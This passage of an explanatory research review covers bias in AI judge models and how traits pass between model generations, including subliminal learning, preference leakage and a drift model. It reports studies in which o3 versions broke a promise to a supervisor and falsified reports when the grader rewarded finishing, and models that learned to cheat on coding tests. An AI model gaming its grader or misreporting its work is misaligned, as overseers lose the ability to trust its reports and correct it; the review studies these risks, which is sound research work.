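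The results also suggest that judges favour their close relatives nearly as much as themselves. Ansari and colleagues found that the two judges from a family ranked the family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. This average combines each judge's treatment of its own answers and its sibling's, but the two can be separated if all judges count equally. Let a be the lift from the answer's author and s the lift from the author's sibling, both relative to the six judges from other families. Then (a + s) / 2 = 1.27. The earlier figure compares the author with seven judges, including the sibling, so a − s/7 = 1.22. Solving the two equations gives about 1.4 places for the author and 1.2 for the sibling.

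Neither of two fixes helped much. Removing the scoring criteria left the average lift at 1.26 places. Naming the author of each answer lowered it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 on the same questions, so the judges didn't need names to favour their own work. The doctors' review of the answers was still unfinished, and the rankings don't show which judges came closest to expert opinion.

### Evidence that the bias is small

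In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the models' own wording by having ten models each choose 20 ingredients for a story from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences. The models then scored one another's choices. These choices differed enough that a simple program could identify which model had made a selection about 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

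Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. But some models made selections that nearly every judge liked, and some judges were more generous than others. After Chae and colleagues controlled for both and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, judges favored their own selections by an average of 0.003 points on a seven-point scale. With all ten judges included, the average was 0.18 points, but an analysis of the same ten that let the bias vary between judges found no significant average effect.

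This is consistent with the findings on written answers. If judges favour familiar wording, their preference should largely disappear when nobody writes anything. Chae and colleagues read their result as evidence against familiarity, since a model's own selections should also be familiar to it. But the sentences were the same for everyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about familiar prose.

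They did find that calling a selection "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points, whether or not the label was true. The medical experiment used the models' names instead, and a judge may not recognize its own name.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious challenge. Earlier research often counted how frequently a judge voted for its own answer when that answer was wrong. But a judge that couldn't answer the question may also be bad at recognising a right answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and counted as bias only how much more often the judge voted for its own.

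On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average of 35.5% of its vote, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0%, which was 19.3 points more than it gave other models', so a substantial bias remained. Across all the tests, poor judgement on hard questions accounted for 89.6% of what earlier methods would have measured as self-preference. Once this was taken into account, about half the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

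This is strong evidence that earlier figures were too high, but it may understate same-family preference. The replacement answers had to be as wrong as the judge's own, but could come from models in the judge's own family. If a Qwen judge favours all Qwen models, subtracting its support for another Qwen model removes some of that bias along with the effect of confusion. Comparing different judges on the same answer, as Awuni and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

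### Nine judges, about two votes

Even judges that don't favor related models can make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had already answered the same question, and their most common answer counted as correct.

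Across pairs of judges, the average correlation between errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges (1 / 0.391). The panel was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time.

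The judges' agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed. They were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 29 of them, an error rate of 9.1%. Independent judges would have been wrong in about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts.

Choosing judges from different families did little to make their errors independent. Errors were only slightly more correlated within families than between them, and the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the panel's effective size to 1.93 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

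Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a judge that disagreed with most people wasn't always clearly wrong. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes. They were worth about two votes on a separate test where they chose the better of two answers. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the sentence pairs. That comparison somewhat favours people, because Kohli drew the human panels from the same annotations that defined the correct answers.

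Shared errors also make judges too lenient. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often 18 models failed the same questions, giving more weight to easy questions because difficulty is less likely to explain a joint failure on them. They also measured how often two models chose the same wrong option. When a judge shared more errors with a candidate in biology and psychology, its approvals of that candidate's answers in law and business tended to be wrong more often. The rank correlations were about 0.5, and slightly lower on a mathematics test.

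If a judge model and a candidate have learned the same false fact, the judge will approve the candidate's error. This could look just like same-family preference, even if the judge doesn't favour related models. A developer that tests a successor with its predecessor is most likely to miss the mistakes that both models make.

### What the remedies fix

The simplest precaution is to choose a judge unrelated to any candidate. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model family exclusively for judging, but warns that bias may survive because different models learn from overlapping text. No candidate then has the advantage of being judged by a relative, but the judge can still share the candidates' errors.

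Models with different family names can also be related. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write and score captions for 4,500 images. Models built on Qwen by different developers tended to favour one another. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, which reused parts of it or material descended from its training process. This is the closest these experiments come to showing an incumbent favouring its own successor, but they can't show whether the shared parts caused the preference.

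A mixed panel dilutes each judge's bias. If the panel had one judge from each of the four families that Awuni and colleagues tested, each family's candidate would get a quarter of the boost it gets from a related judge alone, or 2.1 points for Gemma and about 0.9 for Llama. Gemma would gain little over Llama, but a new developer's model with no related judge on the panel would be at a disadvantage to both.

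Koyama and colleagues found that a panel of five models, weighted to match human scores, greatly reduced the bias in judging captions. The panel's scores agreed with people's slightly better than GPT-4o's alone did on one benchmark (56.4 against 56.1) and somewhat worse on another (59.0 against 61.5). A panel like this takes more compute because every judge must score every answer.

Mixing judges helps much less with shared errors. On three sets of sentence pairs, Kohli found that the best single judge roughly matched or beat the full panel, but identifying that judge requires correct answers to check against. Kuai and colleagues tried giving less weight to judges that shared errors with the candidate or with other judges. A panel of three was right 84.7% of the time by majority vote and 88.2% with the new weights. Weighting judges by accuracy alone gave 88.1%, so nearly all the gain came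 from knowing which judges were accurate.

Human labels can supply that knowledge. To train models that write feedback on stories, Stahl and colleagues used small scoring models trained on people's ratings of 1,920 pieces of feedback, rather than their panel of judge models. The scoring models' results correlated with new human ratings at 0.43, compared with 0.38 for a panel of judge models. The improvement is modest, but it came from outside the model families being compared. Human raters are expensive, though, and often disagree, and like the Spanish professors they may have ties to the candidates. A developer that can't afford to have people grade everything can still use a limited number of human labels to check its judges.

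On tasks with checkable answers, a program can replace the judge or test whether the answers a judge prefers are actually better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, but mostly because those answers were better. Harmful bias persisted, especially on questions the judge had got wrong. Letting the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this bias, although Roytburg and colleagues later found that step-by-step reasoning had inconsistent effects and sometimes increased it.

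A good record on checkable tasks doesn't guarantee fair judgement elsewhere. In tests by Roytburg and colleagues, self-preference almost vanished on mathematics problems but fell by only about two-thirds on questions of truthfulness. Developers need judge models most for advice and open-ended writing, where familiar wording can most influence the verdict.

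## Traits passed from one model to the next in training

If a developer trains the next model on a judge model's verdicts, the judge's preference for familiar wording affects that training as well as the ranking of finished models. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) describes model-written data and judge models as standard in building the most advanced models. The training recipes that Anthropic, DeepSeek and Microsoft have published all include at least one of the two.

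### Ranking answers against written principles

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used roughly ten written principles, applied by a model, in place of the tens of thousands of human judgements about harm that developers had previously collected. Anthropic's later constitution for Claude grew out of this approach.

In the first of the method's two stages, a model trained only to be helpful answers requests that people wrote to provoke bad behaviour. If asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it might recommend an app. The researchers then ask the model to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and to rewrite it. After several rounds, they fine-tune a fresh pretrained model on the final versions.

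In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices, mixed with human judgements about helpfulness, train a scoring model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant at least as harmless as one trained on human judgements of harm, and it was less evasive. Earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the older assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. The model's feedback helped remove a fault that human feedback had introduced, although Bai and colleagues also told the new crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

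The principles are an outside check because people wrote them and the model can't change them, but the model still has to interpret them. A successor might read "harmful" slightly more broadly than its predecessor did, and pass that reading on when it ranks answers for the next model. The effect of the principles would then gradually change while their wording stayed the same, much as trustees can gradually change how they apply a founder's will while still quoting it.

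### Models that score their own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model grade its own answers. They first fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of grading, which they checked against human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer out of 5 three times. The researchers paired the answers with the highest and lowest average scores and trained the model to make the higher-scoring one more likely relative to the lower-scoring one. The updated model produced the pairs for the next round.

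| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Score on school mathematics problems | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Average length of answers (round 1 = 100) | 100 | 142 | 234 |

Two rounds of self-scoring made the model a slightly better judge without any new human rankings, an encouraging sign that models can improve their successors' training. But those rounds added only three points of agreement, while the human-checked grading examples had already raised it from 65.1% to 78.7%.

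Meanwhile the answers more than doubled in length. Judge models tend to favour long answers, so some of the extra wins may reflect length. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and preferred the later models. Three rounds in a single setting aren't enough to tell where the process would end.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a version in which the model also judges its own judgements. A smaller model, Llama 3 8B, wrote up to 11 judgements of an answer, compared them in pairs and learned to produce the ones it rated more accurate. To discourage long answers, the researchers made training favour the shortest answer among those with scores close to the highest.

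Over four rounds, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 25.5% to 39.4%, while a simple rule written by people limited the growth in average length to 3%. With the same rule but no judging of judgements, the win rate reached 35.5%.

The rule did not stop the judge's scores from rising. The average went from about 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds, because the model tended to pick whichever judgement gave the higher score. A uniform rise would cancel out in training, but the scale stops at 5, so answers that once got 4.2 and 4.9 may both end up near the top, where the judge is less able to tell them apart.

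*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical analysis, uses the model's own log-probability for an answer as the reward, so training strengthens whatever the model already favours. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and the only alternative 40%, and each round of training squares the odds. The favourite rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. The model becomes more reliable if the favourite is right, but if the alternative is right, training has nearly eliminated the correct answer.

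### Writing the training text

The examples used for fine-tuning may influence a model's opinions more than the later ranking of its answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 contentious topics at many points during training. GPT-4o labelled each response as supporting, neutral or opposing, and two of the researchers agreed with 92% of a sample of 100 labels.

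Researchers fine-tuned the same small Llama 3 base model on two popular datasets, neither of which was intended to teach it a view on immigration. WildChat contains people's real conversations with GPT-3.5, which tended to give neutral answers or decline to take sides. Training on it made the model 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral about immigration, and most of the change came within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, which consists of model-written tasks and answers, left neutrality almost unchanged but made the model 15 percentage points more likely to support immigration.

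Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, usually changed these stances much less. In standard collections, both answers in a pair tend to take the same side, and a judge can't favor a stance by choosing between two answers that share it. When the researchers built pairs whose answers took opposite sides, preference training did change the model's stances. Even the standard pairs sometimes had a sizeable effect. With one training method, they raised the model's support for action on climate change by 27 points.

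### Traits hidden in unrelated text

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that removing every text that expresses a bad trait can fail to stop a model from passing the trait on to another model. They named this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure and repeat it with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

A teacher model is told to love cats, then asked to continue a list of three-digit numbers. Software discards any output that contains anything except numbers and separators. A student model, which never sees the instruction, trains on about 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student may then say "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

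Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on teacher and student starting from the same parameters. Call the shared starting point θ₀, and suppose that acquiring the trait has moved the teacher by a small amount d, to θ₀ + d. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where the entries of the matrix J give the effect of each parameter on each output. If training reduces the squared difference in outputs, one step of size η moves the student by ηJᵀJd. The overlap between that move and the teacher's own is

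d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|² ≥ 0.

So the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the text is about. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. Even when the student and teacher start with the same parameters, moving towards the teacher makes the trait likely to appear but doesn't ensure it.

Early experiments found no transfer when the teacher and student started from different models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for dogs named dogs 5.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% before training. Tests from Qwen to OLMo, and tests with cats and tigers, also gave no sign of transfer.

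*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) looked for much smaller effects across thousands of training runs. A run counted as showing transfer if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every comparison student did. The comparison students had all learned from teachers with no such preference.

| Teacher and student | Runs showing transfer | Median rise in those runs |
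|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first four rows are for small models from the Pythia series. In every row, chance would have produced far fewer positive runs. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but it is much stronger with one. The results also partly explain how a list of numbers can carry a preference. When Tang and colleagues drew numbers at random with the same frequencies as the teacher's, Pythia students still showed 40% to 92% of the original effect. OLMo models showed only 5% to 36%.

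Using different base models for the teacher and student offers less protection in on-policy distillation, an increasingly common method in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next token. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In 13 of the 30, the teacher with a different base model had more effect than a teacher built from the student's own. The preference passes partly because the teacher's probabilities include its probability for "bear" even when the text never mentions bears. Removing animal names from the comparison greatly reduced the transfer.

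Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile. In their tests, it vanished when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. It also depended on context. One student model named wolves 50% of the time when the conversation began with the same standard instruction as in training, and 13% of the time without it. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all parameters, so the adapter can't be essential, but they used a much smaller model. Most of this research concerns favourite animals, which are easier to measure than honesty or caution.

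*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up traits related to the teacher's, so a developer who screens only for the original trait can miss the change. Earlier research summarised in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that most of the transfer depends on the few tokens where teachers with different traits would have made different predictions, and that leaving those tokens out of training mostly prevents the transfer.

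### When the writer and the judge are related

A successor can learn a style from one model and then score well for that style with a judge related to that model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested this by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of a student model on each set of answers, then had the same three models judge the students against one another. The students were Mistral and Qwen models, made by other developers, so any resemblance to a judge had to come from the answers they were trained on.

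The leakage score compares how two judges rate the same student. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is a fifth above it. Gemini's figure for its own student is also a fifth above average, so the leakage score is 20%.

With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The last figure doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama are fair judges, because the score can't detect a preference they share. If both favor the same style, they will agree about each other's students.

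| Relation between the writer of the training text and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself learned from the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, older and more distant versions | 2.8% |

The row with an intermediate writer is the closest to a line of succession. One Mistral model was trained on GPT-4o's text, and a second was trained on the first one's text. The judges still favoured the second model almost as strongly as the first.

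The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so their preference for those answers did not depend on recognising them. A small program trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style but keep their content cut one leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Style therefore seems to explain much of the students' advantage, though the rewriting may also have slightly changed the answers' quality.

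Leakage also depends on how a developer uses the current model. When Li and colleagues used each writer only to choose between a student's own answers, the leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% from training on the writer's text. Leakage also fell as human-written examples made up more of the mix, but there was no threshold for the model-written share below which it disappeared.

### Losing variety

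Chance alone can reduce variety, so model collapse doesn't require a biased judge. If each generation learns from 20 texts written by the previous one and reproduces their topics in the same proportions, a topic missing from those 20 texts never comes back.

We can measure variety as the probability that two randomly chosen texts have different topics. Each generation keeps, on average, 95% (1 − 1/20) of the previous generation's variety, so about 28% (0.95²⁵) remains after 25 generations.

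If each of the 20 texts has a 10% chance of coming from a fixed stock of human writing with the original mix of topics, variety settles at about 78% of its starting level instead of shrinking towards zero. This happens because the human text can reintroduce topics that the models have lost.

Real training sets are far larger than 20 texts, so loss by chance alone would be much slower. Selection can speed up the loss. If a judge model keeps only the answers it rates as most typical, rare topics and styles disappear even from a very large collection. Human text would help less if it had to pass through the same filter.

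### A simple model of drift

The experiments cover only a few generations, but a simple calculation with invented numbers can illustrate what could happen over many. In this calculation, x measures how far some trait, such as a tendency to flatter users, has moved from what the developer originally wanted. The first model has x = 0, and each later model copies the previous one with a random error of typical size σ.

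Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the typical distance from the original after t generations is σ√t rather than σt, where σ is the typical error per generation. If σ = 1 and t = 25, the distance is 5. It keeps growing, even though no single error is larger than usual and nobody has chosen a direction.

Suppose a fixed outside standard, such as a set of human-labelled answers, now removes a share λ of the accumulated distance each time. Suppose also that training has a steady bias β, perhaps because the judge always slightly prefers flattery. Then

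xₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)xₜ + β + random error.

With λ = 0.2 and σ = 1, the random spread levels off at σ / √(1 − (1 − λ)²) = 1 / √0.36, or about 1.7. The average settles where the pull offsets the bias (λx = β), so x = β/λ, which is 2.5 if β = 0.5. The average has nearly reached this level by the 25th generation, whereas with no outside standard it would be 25 × 0.5 = 12.5.

An outside standard therefore limits the shift caused by a steady bias but doesn't eliminate it. Doubling the pull to 0.4 or halving the bias halves the remaining shift to 1.25. The standard must also stay fixed, because if the developer compares each model only with its predecessor, nothing pulls later models back towards the original aim, and the distance grows as if λ were 0.

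The growth in answer length resembles a bias with no pull to counter it, and the rule favouring short answers supplied that pull. But length is easy to measure, and the researchers knew to look for it. A trait that nobody measures has no such pull by default (λ = 0). The mathematical model also assumes a constant bias, but the self-rewarding model's answers grew faster in the third round than in the second.

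### Successors that side with the grader

A successor might learn to find out what its grader rewards without adopting the grader's values. Such a model would behave exactly like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewarded what the developer intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to distinguish the two kinds of model.

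Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several points in a training run that aimed to improve ability and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what the leaders want, and never showed a model acting on this information.

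In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training. A test that tempted the model to falsify reports produced a similar pattern.

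To check whether the later version was simply better at absorbing documents, Højmark and colleagues set different authorities against each other on harmless questions of coding style. During training, the model became more likely to side with the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders or European law. Its preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little.

They also tested models that had learned to cheat on coding tests during training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. One of these shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Another shifted by 15 points, compared with 2.

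All the evidence about change during training comes from one run, and the tasks were mostly short. These versions had not had the safety training that OpenAI's released models get. The invented grader was an automated code checker, so the results apply to graders in general, not to judge models specifically. Within those limits, the 78-point gap is hard to explain unless the models were somewhat sensitive to what the grader rewards.

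For a line of models, this would be an odd kind of inheritance, because the successor would follow its predecessor's preferences only while the predecessor graded it, and would then follow the next grader's. If the successor became a judge itself, its verdicts might depend on what it expected its own trainers to reward. Højmark and colleagues did not test this.

### Whether a good model would correct its successors

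The hopeful view is that a model with good values would notice and fix faults in its successor. Weston and Foerster expect AI systems to help find solutions to their own flaws, though they want human researchers to stay involved at every step. Three results support the hopeful view. In the constitutional method, repeated criticism and revision made answers progressively less harmful. The self-rewarding model improved as a judge, and Claude successfully trained other models to do better on public tests of misbehaviour.

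In the drift model, if each AI model reversed 80% of the random error in copying itself, the typical distance after 25 generations would be 1 instead of 5. The distance would still grow slowly, because each model would correct its successor towards itself, including any errors it had inherited. This process would not correct a bias in the model's own judgement.

A well-meaning corrector would also miss some faults. A model that searches lists of numbers for signs of a preference will probably find none, and the judges in the leakage experiments didn't recognise the students they favoured. In the o3 tests, good behaviour could depend on what the grader rewarded, so a corrector that only looked at behaviour under grading might wrongly conclude that it had succeeded.

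Measurement from outside can catch some of what a corrector misses. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) first compared two samples from the same unchanged model to check that the measured difference was zero, a precaution borrowed from laboratory scales. He then fine-tuned models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, to see how large a share produced a detectable change. The method could detect shifts of a few percentage points.

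One of his two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning switched on, its answers looked no worse than after training on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, and they became visibly worse only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. A developer who tested such a model only in its usual setting could easily have approved it as a successor.

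Kaplan's instrument also relies on a judge model, but he argues that the judge needn't be perfect. If it has the same biases before and after a change, they cancel out in the comparison, unless the judge can't detect any part of the change. This is a good reason to keep using an old judge when better ones become available, at least for measuring drift.

Whether a developer notices a gradual change also depends on which models it compares. Suppose a test can detect shifts of 3 percentage points or more, and each new model complies with harmful requests 1 percentage point more often than the last. Comparing each model with its predecessor would never detect the change, but comparing it with the original would detect it at the third generation, if the developer had kept the original model, the questions and the judge.
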